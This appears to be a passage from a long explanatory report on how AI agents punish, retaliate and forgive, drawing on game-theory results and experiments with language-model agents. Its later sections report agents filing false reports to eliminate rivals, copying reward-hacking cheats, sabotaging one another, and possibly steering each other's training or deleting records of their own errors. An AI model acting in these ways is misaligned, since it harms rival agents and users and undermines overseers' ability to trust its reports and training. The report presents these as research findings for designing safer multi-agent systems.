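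A generous player does badly against someone who never cooperates. A constant defector earns 2.33 points a round against it, but only 1 point against a tit-for-tat player. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reports similar limits for another forgiving strategy, which was powerful when players made mistakes but failed when cooperation was worth too little or when exploiters dominated the population.

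A generous player also rarely finishes ahead of its opponent. According to Axelrod's *Overview of past Tournaments*, the documentation of a software library for these games, generous tit-for-tat came second in average score in Stewart and Plotkin's tournament but only 18th in wins. The strategy therefore suits an agent that wants a high score rather than one that wants to beat each rival.

People tend to cooperate more with generous strategies than with extortionate ones. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* describes games between people and computer strategies, some generous, though not versions of tit-for-tat, and others designed to extort an unequal share. People cooperated 67.7% of the time with the generous strategies and 34.2% with the extortionate ones, although both kinds gave them similar incentives to cooperate. The generous strategies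 also earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. Cooperation with the generous strategies rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten, so people did not learn to exploit them.

### Accepting a deserved penalty

Generous tit-for-tat forgives at random, so deliberate offences go unpunished as often as mistakes. Contrite tit-for-tat considers who was at fault. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, explain it by giving each player good or bad standing. A player loses good standing by defecting without good reason and regains it by cooperating. A player in good standing can defect against one in bad standing and remain in good standing. A contrite player defects only in that situation.

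Suppose A defects by mistake. In the next round, B punishes A, while A cooperates and so regains its good standing. A does not retaliate because the penalty was deserved, and both cooperate from then on. In the two-agent model, b is 0 for a deserved penalty and stays at 1 for an undeserved one.

Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, does not require players to determine who was at fault. A player cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round, and defects if their moves differed. If both players use this strategy and one defects by mistake, their moves differ, so both defect in the next round. Their moves then match, so both go back to cooperating.

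The table shows A's move followed by B's in each round, with C for cooperate and D for defect. In the third column, both players cooperate in the first round but B mistakes A's move for a defection.

| Strategy of both players | A defects by mistake | B misreads A's move | Long-run points per round for a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | DC, CD, DC, CD… | CC, CD, DC, CD… | 1 |
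| Generous tit-for-tat | Two retaliations on average | Two retaliations on average | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | DC, CD, CC, CC… | CC, CD, DC, CD… | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | DC, DD, CC, CC… | CC, CD, DD, CC… | 3 |

Contrition fails when the players disagree about what happened. If B mistakes A's cooperation for defection, B punishes A and believes the punishment is justified. A sees an unprovoked defection and punishes B in return, which looks unprovoked to B. They then alternate like two tit-for-tat players, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. The same could happen to a moderator and a seller if one's log recorded a delivery as late and the other's as on time. A shared log that both trusted would remove this cause of disagreement.

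Players using win-stay, lose-shift recover from both kinds of error, but they are easy to exploit. They cooperate every other round against a constant defector, so the defector alternates between earning 5 points and 1. It averages 3, as much as it would earn by cooperating. Win-stay, lose-shift players can also exploit someone who always cooperates. After one accidental defection, the two players' moves differ in every later round, so the win-stay, lose-shift player never stops defecting. A moderator following this rule would repeat a mistaken suspension for as long as the seller put up with it, which looks much like an own-record loop.

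Boerlijst and colleagues simulated populations that began with only constant defectors. New strategies appeared at random, and those with higher payoffs spread. With a temptation payoff of 5.5, 79 of 100 populations ended up with contrite tit-for-tat or close relatives. With a temptation payoff of 3.5, 71 did, and another 20 ended up with win-stay, lose-shift or similar strategies. Players sometimes made wrong moves but never misread each other's moves, which favoured contrite tit-for-tat. Boerlijst and colleagues also describe a variant of win-stay, lose-shift called Prudent Pavlov, which withstands both kinds of error.

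The best strategy also depends on the other players. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that generosity is highly effective when the others have not adapted to errors, and that contrition restores cooperation even faster when they have. Unfamiliar agents from other companies probably have not adapted to errors, while copies of one well-designed agent that interact with each other could have.

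### Many partners and long records

An agent that deals with many others at once can retaliate against one partner for what another did. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* models this spillover and finds that it makes forgiveness harder to calibrate. The most generous a player can be while still resisting a constant defector falls as spillovers become more common and as players have more partners. The level of generosity that gives cooperators the largest advantage over a defector first rises with spillovers and then falls. A forgiveness rate of one third, calculated for two players, may therefore be too generous in a busy marketplace.

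A long record can help here, even though longer histories made many of Liu and colleagues' agents less cooperative. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) introduces Longterm TFT, a strategy that compares a partner's defections with the number that errors alone would produce:

z = (defections after my cooperation − p × N) / √(p(1 − p)N)

N is the number of times the player has cooperated, and p is the error rate. When the square root is below 1, the formula uses 1 instead. If p is 5% and N is 100, a partner that always tries to return cooperation will still defect about 5 times. With 7 defections, z is 0.9, which could easily happen by chance, but with 12, z is 3.2, which is very unlikely to.

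A moderator could use the same formula on late deliveries. If there were 100 deliveries and 5% normally go wrong, five would be expected, so seven entries in a log are weak evidence of a pattern. The calculation requires a good estimate of the error rate, which the strategy's designers assumed the player knew from the start. It also requires a record of the deliveries that went well, which a log of suspensions leaves out.

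### Caps, graduated penalties and expiry

A group can also use rules to restrain its members, without relying on their strategies. The table lists four that the marketplace's owner might impose on the moderator.

| Rule | Example | Effect in the two-agent model | How an offender could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | No suspension lasts more than a day | Limits how high sanctions can climb | Commit offences that are worth a day's suspension |
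| Proportion | Impose at most half the harm suffered | Keeps b at 0.5 or less | Commit offences whose harm is hard to measure |
| Graduated sanctions | First a warning, then an hour, then a day | Lowers u for a first offence | Open a new account after each warning |
| Expiry | Ignore suspensions more than 30 days old | Lowers a | Wait 31 days between offences |

A proportionality rule lowers the gain, b, provided that agents can measure harm accurately, whereas a cap leaves the gain unchanged below the cap. If the people in Shergill and colleagues' experiment had aimed to return 70% of the force they felt, and still overshot by 38%, b would have been 0.97, just low enough for the force to fade.

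In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political economist Elinor Ostrom drew eight principles from communities that had successfully managed shared resources, such as pastures and irrigation canals, for generations. One is graduated sanctions, under which penalties start small and rise with the seriousness and number of offences. A small first penalty gives someone who made a mistake little to resent. In the two-agent model with a gain of 0.8, a first suspension of 10 hours leads to 50 hours of suspensions in all, while a first suspension of 1 hour leads to 5.

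When the gain is above 1, starting with a small sanction only delays escalation. At a gain of 1.1, a quarrel that starts with 1 hour passes 10 hours in round 25. Graduated sanctions can even increase the gain if the moderator counts its own past penalties instead of confirmed offences. Escalating penalties worked among the language-model agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, but that experiment did not test retaliation.

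Expiry works like a shorter history length, and it loses useful information for the same reason. It also does little if each new penalty resets the expiry date of the old ones. Agents in a quarrel keep adding penalties, so the old ones would never expire.

### Leaving punishment to a third party

When a neutral party imposes the penalty, the offender has less reason to attack the victim but can still attack the punisher. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that Balafoutas and colleagues ran in 2014. One player could take money from another, and a third could punish the taker. In some games, the taker could then punish the third player.

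Many takers were willing to retaliate against third parties, and third parties punished much less when they faced this threat. The threat did not make takers more selfish in this one-shot game. A third party is therefore most useful if offenders cannot retaliate against it. But such a punisher can still have an own-record loop, and it can abuse its power, as the organisation that ran the central system did in one of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' towns.

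In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents harvested a shared resource that grew back after each harvest. Candidates proposed policies and the other agents voted. Elected leadership improved the group's welfare score by 55.4% and its survival time by 128.6%. The leader set a policy and reported on the harvest, but its only sanction against agents that took too much was criticism. The results therefore support electing a leader to coordinate the group more than they support electing one to punish its members.

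### Talking and apologising

Laboratory games often let people fine one another without explanation, so the person fined has to guess the reason. Andrighetto and colleagues tested whether messages would help. They put 192 students in Valencia into fixed groups of four with permanent identifying numbers. In rounds 11 to 20, players could fine one another and then fine back.

In one version, players who fined someone could attach a message saying how much people should contribute and why. In another, anybody who used the counter-punishment stage had to write to the target. A third version had both kinds of message and a fourth had neither. Contributions and earnings were higher in all three versions with messages than in the one without. Having both kinds of message worked about as well as having only one.

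Communication probably helped most by making the norm clear, which lowers u because fewer people break it. Players also used the messages at the counter-punishment stage to tell others how much to contribute. The messages don't seem to have worked mainly by reducing revenge, since the amount of punishment did not differ significantly between versions and there was only some indication that counter-punishment fell. Among language-model agents, communication may make the norm clearer without ending punishment, which outweighed the benefit of communication in Madmoun and Lahlou's main public goods game.

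An apology could lower b, because it gives the injured party a reason to overlook a mistake. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* presents an evolutionary model in which players who break an agreement can give up some of their payoff to apologise. Forgiveness survives in this model if apologies are sincere, and sincere apologies increase cooperation. Language-model agents can write an apology with almost no effort, so undoing a lockout or paying compensation would be more convincing.

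### Letting everyone see who punished whom

Hiding the punisher's identity prevents targeted revenge, but *In Broad Daylight*, by Kamei and Putterman, found that complete openness can work better. In the experiment, 324 Brown University students played 15 rounds of the public goods game in fixed groups of four, with the usual multiplier and price of punishment. The versions of the game differed in what players knew and whom they could punish.

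In the most successful version, everybody saw who had punished whom, and a display in every round reminded them of past punishments. A second punishment stage let any player punish any other, so even players who were not the victim could punish an unfair punisher. Contributions and earnings were significantly higher than in a comparison version without this stage. In the worst version, players learned only who had punished them, could punish only those people back, and saw no history. Contributions and earnings were lower than in its comparison version, though the evidence for this was weaker. The other four versions with a chance to punish punishers made no significant difference.

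Openness seems to have worked by changing whom people punished, since the total amount of punishment was similar in all versions. In the two versions with full information and a second stage, unfair punishment drew between 3 and 15 times as much counter-punishment per point as fair punishment did. In the corresponding versions where players knew only who had punished them, unfair punishment drew less counter-punishment per point than fair punishment. The selective revenge under full information resembles contrite tit-for-tat, since people accept deserved fines and resist undeserved ones. But there were few cases, and direct tests found no statistically significant difference between versions.

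Openness lowered contributions in Denant-Boemont and colleagues' experiment, but players got new labels every round. In the successful version of Kamei and Putterman's experiment at Brown, players kept their numbers and saw a summary of past behaviour. Perhaps openness helps only if a reputation can last. However, Kamei and Putterman's open versions differed from the others in what information players had, whom they could punish and whether they kept their numbers, so openness alone may not explain the result.

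A cooling-off period is another possible remedy, though the delay itself may have little effect. The harm from one-sided information disappeared when players could retaliate only after the next round of contributions. It also largely disappeared when players could retaliate immediately and saw a history of punishments against them.

### Contracts, mediators and reputations

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several arrangements for getting language-model agents to cooperate. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the same four kinds of game that Liu and colleagues used. They told each agent to maximise its own points.

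Two of the arrangements replace punishment with an agreement made in advance. A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. It might, for example, cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. A contract moves points between players depending on what they do. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, both players earn 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and leaves the other with 0. If a contract makes a lone defector pay the other player 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating is best whatever the other player does. The agents wrote and voted on the proposals themselves.

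In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

| Arrangement | Average payoff | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their recent moves shown | 0.32 | – |
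| New partners, with their earlier partners' moves shown too | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediators have an advantage over costly punishment. An agreed payment transfers points instead of destroying them, and nobody has to decide to impose it, so there is no new decision to resent. This should keep both u and b low. But the experiment made contracts binding, and it measured cooperation rather than how agents respond to sanctions. Real agents would need somebody to enforce the payments, and a cheated agent might still retaliate outside the contract.

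The results for reputation seem to conflict with Kamei and Putterman's, because the fuller record gave slightly lower payoffs. In principle, agents need the fuller record to judge a partner's standing, because a partner that defected last round may have been exploiting someone or punishing an exploiter, and only the history of the player it defected against can show which. The models apparently made little use of this extra information. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected, and they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history yet.

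The difference between the two records was small compared with the uncertainty, and the settings were very different. The students stayed with the same three people and saw a record of fines, while the models met a new partner every round and saw a record of moves. Still, publishing a log of sanctions will not by itself make agents judge those sanctions fairly. Tewolde and colleagues also cite earlier work in which older language models were more forgiving than people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so a model's behaviour with one familiar partner may be a poor guide to its behaviour among strangers.

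### The price of restraint

A penalty deters less if the group caps or forgives it. In the public goods example, free-riding earns a player 12 extra tokens, and the three contributors fine that player a total of 27. Free-riding is profitable if the player expects this fine less than 44% of the time (12/27), or if a cap keeps the total fine below 12 tokens, even when the fine is certain. Contrition and selective revenge weaken deterrence less than general leniency does, because they keep the penalty for the original offence and remove only the retaliation against that penalty. However, they require agents to agree on who was at fault.

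A group can also become so restrained that nobody checks for problems. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams*, using teams of Claude agents with no sanctions and no conflicting orders. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but it could not do both. A project manager divided the work among eight coders, and the researchers compared the result with a single agent's work.

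Teams of Mythos Preview agents wrote programs that caught a share of the sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program or to fix a danger when they found one. Averaged over the models, the gap was 24 points, and it shrank to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

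Asking the coders to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked much better. The most reliable measure combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager. The gaps were smaller on a second task, recommending news articles, and a lead without the specification helped less consistently there.

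The safety lead repaired faults and did not penalise the coder who had caused them. A group of agents could likewise separate repair from punishment. If a designated agent can remove a misleading offer from a marketplace without suspending the seller, the harm ends and the seller has less to retaliate against. The group would then need penalties only for sellers that keep posting such offers. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only cooperative teams, and a seller that profits from misleading offers might still resist their removal.

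## Which of these restraints can be trained?

Rules such as caps on penalties need somebody to enforce them, and agents from different companies may meet where nobody does. An agent trained to show restraint would bring that restraint to those encounters. What an agent learns depends on the examples it imitates or the outcomes that earn it reward. Developers could train agents to reason about the future, let them learn against other agents, teach them principles along with the reasons for them, discourage spite, or have them practise tidying their records and handing disputes to a person. Researchers have tested the first two in repeated games. No experiment seems to have trained a language model on the whole task of penalising real offences without starting a feud.

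### Reasoning about the future

Liu and colleagues, whose agents often cooperated less when they saw more history, also tried to reverse the decline. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, training the finished model a little further on examples of reasoning from the public goods game. They chose examples that dwelt on long-term consequences, regardless of the move that followed. They then tested the model on the same game and three others.

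| Cooperation (%) | 2 rounds visible, before → after | 80 rounds visible, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game (used in training) | 74.9 → 99.9 | 50.3 → 99.9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 96.9 → 100 | 85.3 → 100 |
| Trust game | 37.8 → 92.1 | 34.8 → 100 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 25.2 → 71.0 | 16.6 → 95.9 |

The cooperative move had a different name in the traveler's dilemma, and the prisoner's dilemma used names that never appeared in training, so the model had not just memorised a label. It also did about as well as before on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and coding.

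The model may have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead, since 98% of the selected examples ended in cooperation. Training another copy on cooperative examples without any forward-looking reasoning would help settle this. If that copy did equally well, the reasoning would not explain the model's performance.

In the traveler's dilemma with 5, 20 or 40 visible rounds, one or two of the eight runs at each length (12% to 25%) still fell into mutual defection. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning lowered u, the rate of new provocations, more than b, the response to them. Such an agent would seem restrained until a provocation occurred, and could then still escalate.

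Near-total cooperation also doesn't show that the model can resist exploitation, because the agents played copies of themselves. In Liu's prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional cooperator would earn nothing against a constant defector. Liu and colleagues describe the fine-tuning as a way to investigate why cooperation declines, not as a practical solution.

### Learning against other agents

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to deal with partners who respond to its actions, but the simplest version makes language models greedier. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) had several open models play two-player games against themselves and rewarded each player for its own score. Models from every family they tested became greedy. In the prisoner's dilemma, they began with some cooperation and drifted into mutual defection.

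One of the games, Trust-and-Split, requires conversation. Two players divide ten coins each round. Each holds a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. They exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. Over many rounds, both do best if the player who values the coins more always gets all of them. The greedy agents told each other their hands honestly, but then both claimed all the coins.

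Piche and colleagues then used a method called Advantage Alignment. It is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent learns to influence how others learn. An advantage is a measure of how much better things went after a move than they usually do. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a move more likely if the agent's own advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

weight on a move = own advantage + β·γ × (sum of own earlier advantages, discounted by age) × partner's advantage

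Here β sets how much the partner's result matters, and γ, a number below 1, makes older rounds count for less. Suppose β·γ is 0.5, and a generous move has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its partner. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to +2, the weight is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, so training makes generosity more likely. If they add up to −2, the weight is −4, and training makes it less likely. When the agent has been doing badly, the formula can also reinforce moves that hurt the partner. It therefore trains the agent to retaliate, though the retaliation should stop once the agent's results improve.

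The table shows the average points per round that each kind of agent earned in Trust-and-Split.

| Agent trained on | Against a partner trained on its own score | Against a partner trained on the joint score | Against an Advantage Alignment partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own score | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| The joint score | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

Agents trained on the joint score did almost perfectly with each other, but greedy partners exploited them badly. Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy partners and cooperated fairly well with each other. In one game, an agent answered a greedy claim with one of its own in round 7, then cooperated again in round 9 after its partner had.

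The researchers also trained new agents to earn as much as possible from a fixed opponent. These agents learned to cooperate with an Advantage Alignment agent, but they learned to cheat GPT-OSS-120B running with little reasoning. They sometimes cheated by insisting that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted.

These are the best results so far for training a language model to punish and then stop. But two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, ended in malformed output. The trained agents also exploited partners that always cooperated. Training requires knowing how well the partner is doing, which a rival company is unlikely to reveal. The finished agent doesn't need this information.

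The main results also come from games without accidental defections. Piche and colleagues compare the learned behaviour to tit-for-tat, and two tit-for-tat players can repeat a single mistake indefinitely. Agents could therefore score well against copies of themselves and still have a gain of 1, where each defection provokes one in return. Training with random errors would reward agents for recovering from them, but these agents would need testing against partners that disguise deliberate defections as errors.

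Training with varied partners can strongly affect whether agents learn to cooperate. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small networks, not language models, in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each network played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs with randomly chosen habits. The networks had to work out from play what kind of opponent they faced, and they learned to cooperate. When the researchers removed the simple programs, or told the networks whom they were playing, both sides ended up defecting. The programs often acted at random, so the networks also had to cope with some noise.

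Playing varied opponents taught the networks to adapt during a game. This made them vulnerable to extortion, where one player pushes the other into giving more than it gets back. When two networks had each learned to extort, they pushed each other towards cooperation. This way of learning to cooperate is less reassuring, because a partner that does not push back might be extorted.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two copies of a small Gemma model to play the prisoner's dilemma against each other in 20-round episodes. One copy updated its weights after every episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five, so its reward reflected how its partner had changed in the meantime. The shaper ended up earning 3.96 points a round and its partner 0.10. When neither copy was a shaper, both earned 1. When the researchers changed the shaper's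 reward so that it scored highest under mutual cooperation, the same method produced cooperation.

A partner that earns 0.10 and keeps cooperating has almost stopped retaliating. This would be an excellent result if gain were the only measure, so a test of restraint must also check that agents still respond to real offences.

### Teaching the reasons

Developers can also train a model on principles and explanations, in the hope that it will apply them in situations nobody foresaw. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) tested this on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training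 directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

If this carries over to sanctions, a moderator trained only on sample disputes might learn to pass tests that use similar disputes, while training it on explanations of why penalties should be proportionate and eventually end might have a broader effect. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, since some kinds of training can carry over even if most do not, but neither is about agents that punish one another.

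Restraint may be especially hard to train in groups of agents. *Aligning AI Teams* cites earlier evidence that the effects of training a single agent do not always carry over to a team. In its own results, Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single-agent safety on one task and the smallest on another, so one good score proves little. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that teaching models to respond well to people does not solve the problems of groups, including punishment cascades and failures of repair.

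Knowing a principle may not be enough either. Anthropic concludes from its experiments that every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources of information have their own incentives, but lacked "a disposition to act on that knowledge without prompting". A model might similarly explain why feuds are wasteful and still take part in one. Some principles could even prolong a feud, for example if both sides have learned only that wrongdoers should face consequences. Training would also have to cover how to accept a deserved penalty and when to stop imposing one.

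### Reducing spite and vengefulness

Spite is a willingness to accept a loss in order to harm somebody else, and vengefulness is spite towards somebody who has done harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, has proposed investigating how such preferences arise. Developers might be able to prevent them even in an AI whose other goals have gone wrong.

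A simple formula shows how rewards could create spite:

value of an outcome = own payoff − s × other's payoff

A spiteful agent puts a positive weight, s, on another agent's losses. In the public goods game, a fine that costs the punisher 3 tokens and the target 9 is worth −3 + 9s to the punisher, so an agent imposes it out of spite alone if s is above one third. Training that rewards an agent for its lead over a rival sets s at 1, which makes this fine worth 6 tokens. A developer who wants less spite therefore has reason not to reward agents for outscoring rivals.

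Rewarding the joint score sets s at −1, so the same fine counts as a loss of 12. This removes the motive for spite, but greedy partners exploited the agents Piche trained this way. Setting s at 0 doesn't guarantee cooperation either, because the agents that learned from their own scores became greedy without any reward for hurting their partners.

Advantage Alignment lets s vary. An agent that has been doing well learns as if s were negative, and one that has been doing badly learns as if s were positive. The best-tested method for resisting exploitation thus trains a limited kind of vengefulness, so developers can't simply minimize it. An agent that will never accept a loss to make an offender lose also won't accept one to punish offenders on behalf of others.

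Ye and Steinhardt provide evidence on how training affects hostile sanctions. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on bad advice and insecure code, data unrelated to sanctions or competition. In the simulated marketing and chatbot markets, agents running this model filed a larger share of false reports against their competitors than agents fine-tuned on good advice and secure code. Only the first group wrote in their reasoning about using reports to eliminate rivals.

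In the fishing environment, however, most of the same agents' reports were accurate. An agent competing for customers benefits from removing any competitor, while one in a shared fishery benefits from reporting those who overfish. Ye and Steinhardt conclude that the abuse was strategic, and a purely spiteful agent would probably have filed false reports in the fishery too. The experiment still shows that unrelated training can change how agents use sanctions, so developers should retest their use of sanctions after any further training.

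Experimenters could measure spite more directly by letting an agent give up some of its own payoff to reduce a stranger's, in secret and with no further rounds. The most it will give up per token destroyed is an estimate of s. If that amount rises after the stranger has harmed the agent, the increase measures vengefulness. Comparing these amounts before and after training would show whether training had changed the preference or only the agent's public behaviour.

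### Tidying the record or asking a person

An agent might also learn to manage its own memory. Liu and colleagues suggest selective forgetting and better summaries as future work, but have not trained agents to use them. Training could compare the penalties that two copies of the moderator give in the same case, where one copy reads the agent's notes and the other reads the full facts without the earlier penalties. The agent would earn more reward the closer the two penalties were. Notes that described one network failure as "repeatedly suspended" would score badly.

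Adding corrections to the record may be too weak a remedy. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked on tasks with automated checks and could see their teammates' submissions. Most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

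By analogy, a moderator might copy a suspension even if it is marked "overturned on appeal". The effect could well be weaker, because cheating helps an agent pass its task and a needless suspension usually does not. Vaid's agents were also copying their teammates, not their own earlier actions. Still, it may be safer to remove overturned penalties from what the agent reads and keep the complete log for human overseers. If agents could edit the only copy, training might teach them to delete evidence of their own mistakes.

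An agent that can't settle a dispute could refer it to a person. Some of the Claude agents that sabotaged one another eventually did this, but Anthropic was only observing their behaviour and did not test a way to train it. Anthropic describes a tension between wanting agents to work unsupervised and wanting them to stop and defer when a situation is unclear.

The training signal would have to penalize both mistakes. Suppose the penalty is 100 points for a wrongful suspension and 5 for asking a person. The moderator should then ask whenever the chance that its suspension is wrong exceeds 5%. If the penalty for asking is too high, the moderator will act alone, and if it is too low, people may receive so many disputes that they approve whatever the agent suggests. An agent can also refer a dispute to attack a rival, as the false reports in Ye and Steinhardt's markets show. Training should therefore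 reward referrals for their accuracy, not just their frequency.

### When agents steer each other's training

Training agents together creates another hazard. If agents interact while they attempt their training tasks, one agent can help or hinder another and so affect which behaviour earns reward. Khoriaty and Riché (2026) call the deliberate use of this power "social sanction gaming" in *Social Sanction Gaming gives Multi-Agent AIs Powerful Control over their Reinforcement*. They describe their argument as "conceptual and speculative" and do not report agents doing this.

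Small amounts of interference could add up. Suppose half of all attempts are forgiving and half are harsh, and both styles would normally succeed equally often. Some agents prefer harshness, so they help harsh partners and obstruct forgiving ones until 60% of harsh attempts succeed and 40% of forgiving ones do. If each stage of training makes a style more common in proportion to its success, harsh attempts rise to 60% of the total after one stage and 88% after five. Real training is more complicated, but the direction would be the same.

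This would be an own-record loop that works through the weights, in which agents' past sanctions make their successors harsher. Khoriaty and Riché point out that, depending on how designers set the rewards, the steering agent may lose little reward, so training may do little to discourage the behaviour. They add that the behaviour could also occur by accident if agents meant to train separately found a way to interact.

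Garcia Segura's shaper makes part of the argument more plausible, because it used only its moves to change what its partner learned. But the researchers had trained it to earn reward this way. No one has shown that an agent would choose to steer training to spread a trait it prefers. Ordinary reciprocity also affects what partners learn, so a designer can't remove all such influence without also stopping partners from learning that defection has consequences.

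As a precaution, developers could include scripted partners in training, whose responses the learning agents can't change. They could also check whether forgiving attempts fail more often when certain agents are present. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This could help developers detect spreading harshness, but working out whether an agent intended it would be harder.

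### A test for trained restraint

A trained agent should pass four tests before anyone relies on its restraint.

| Condition | What the experimenters do | The agent passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar partners | Pair it with models and scripts it did not meet in training | The gain is below 1 with every partner |
| Errors | Insert a mistaken sanction, and separately misreport a harmless move | Sanctions fade after either error |
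| Long histories | Vary the number of visible rounds, and show or hide its own past sanctions | The gain stays below 1 in every version |
| Real violations | Have a partner keep breaking a clear rule | Breaking the rule earns the partner less than keeping it |

The first condition depends on the partner as well as the agent. Suppose a partner keeps no record and returns sanctions at 1.5 times their strength, while the agent's record has a pull of a = 0.2. By the two-agent condition, the quarrel fades only if (1 − 0.2) × 1 exceeds 1.5·b, which requires the agent's b to be below about 0.53. An agent that retaliates at all cannot guarantee that its quarrels will fade with every partner, so the experimenters should state how aggressive the test partners were.

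They also need many runs. The average gain could be 0.6 even if sanctions grow without limit in a few runs, like the few that collapsed in Liu's fine-tuning experiment. If 300 independent runs produce no escalation, the experimenters can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such runs would escalate. If they do only eight runs and see no escalation, the true rate could still be about 30%.

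Piche and colleagues have tested parts of this by pitting their agents against greedy partners and against new agents trained to exploit them. Their main results do not include inserted errors or varied history lengths. Experimenters should report the four results separately, because an agent that always cooperates would pass the first three tests perfectly but never punish an offender.
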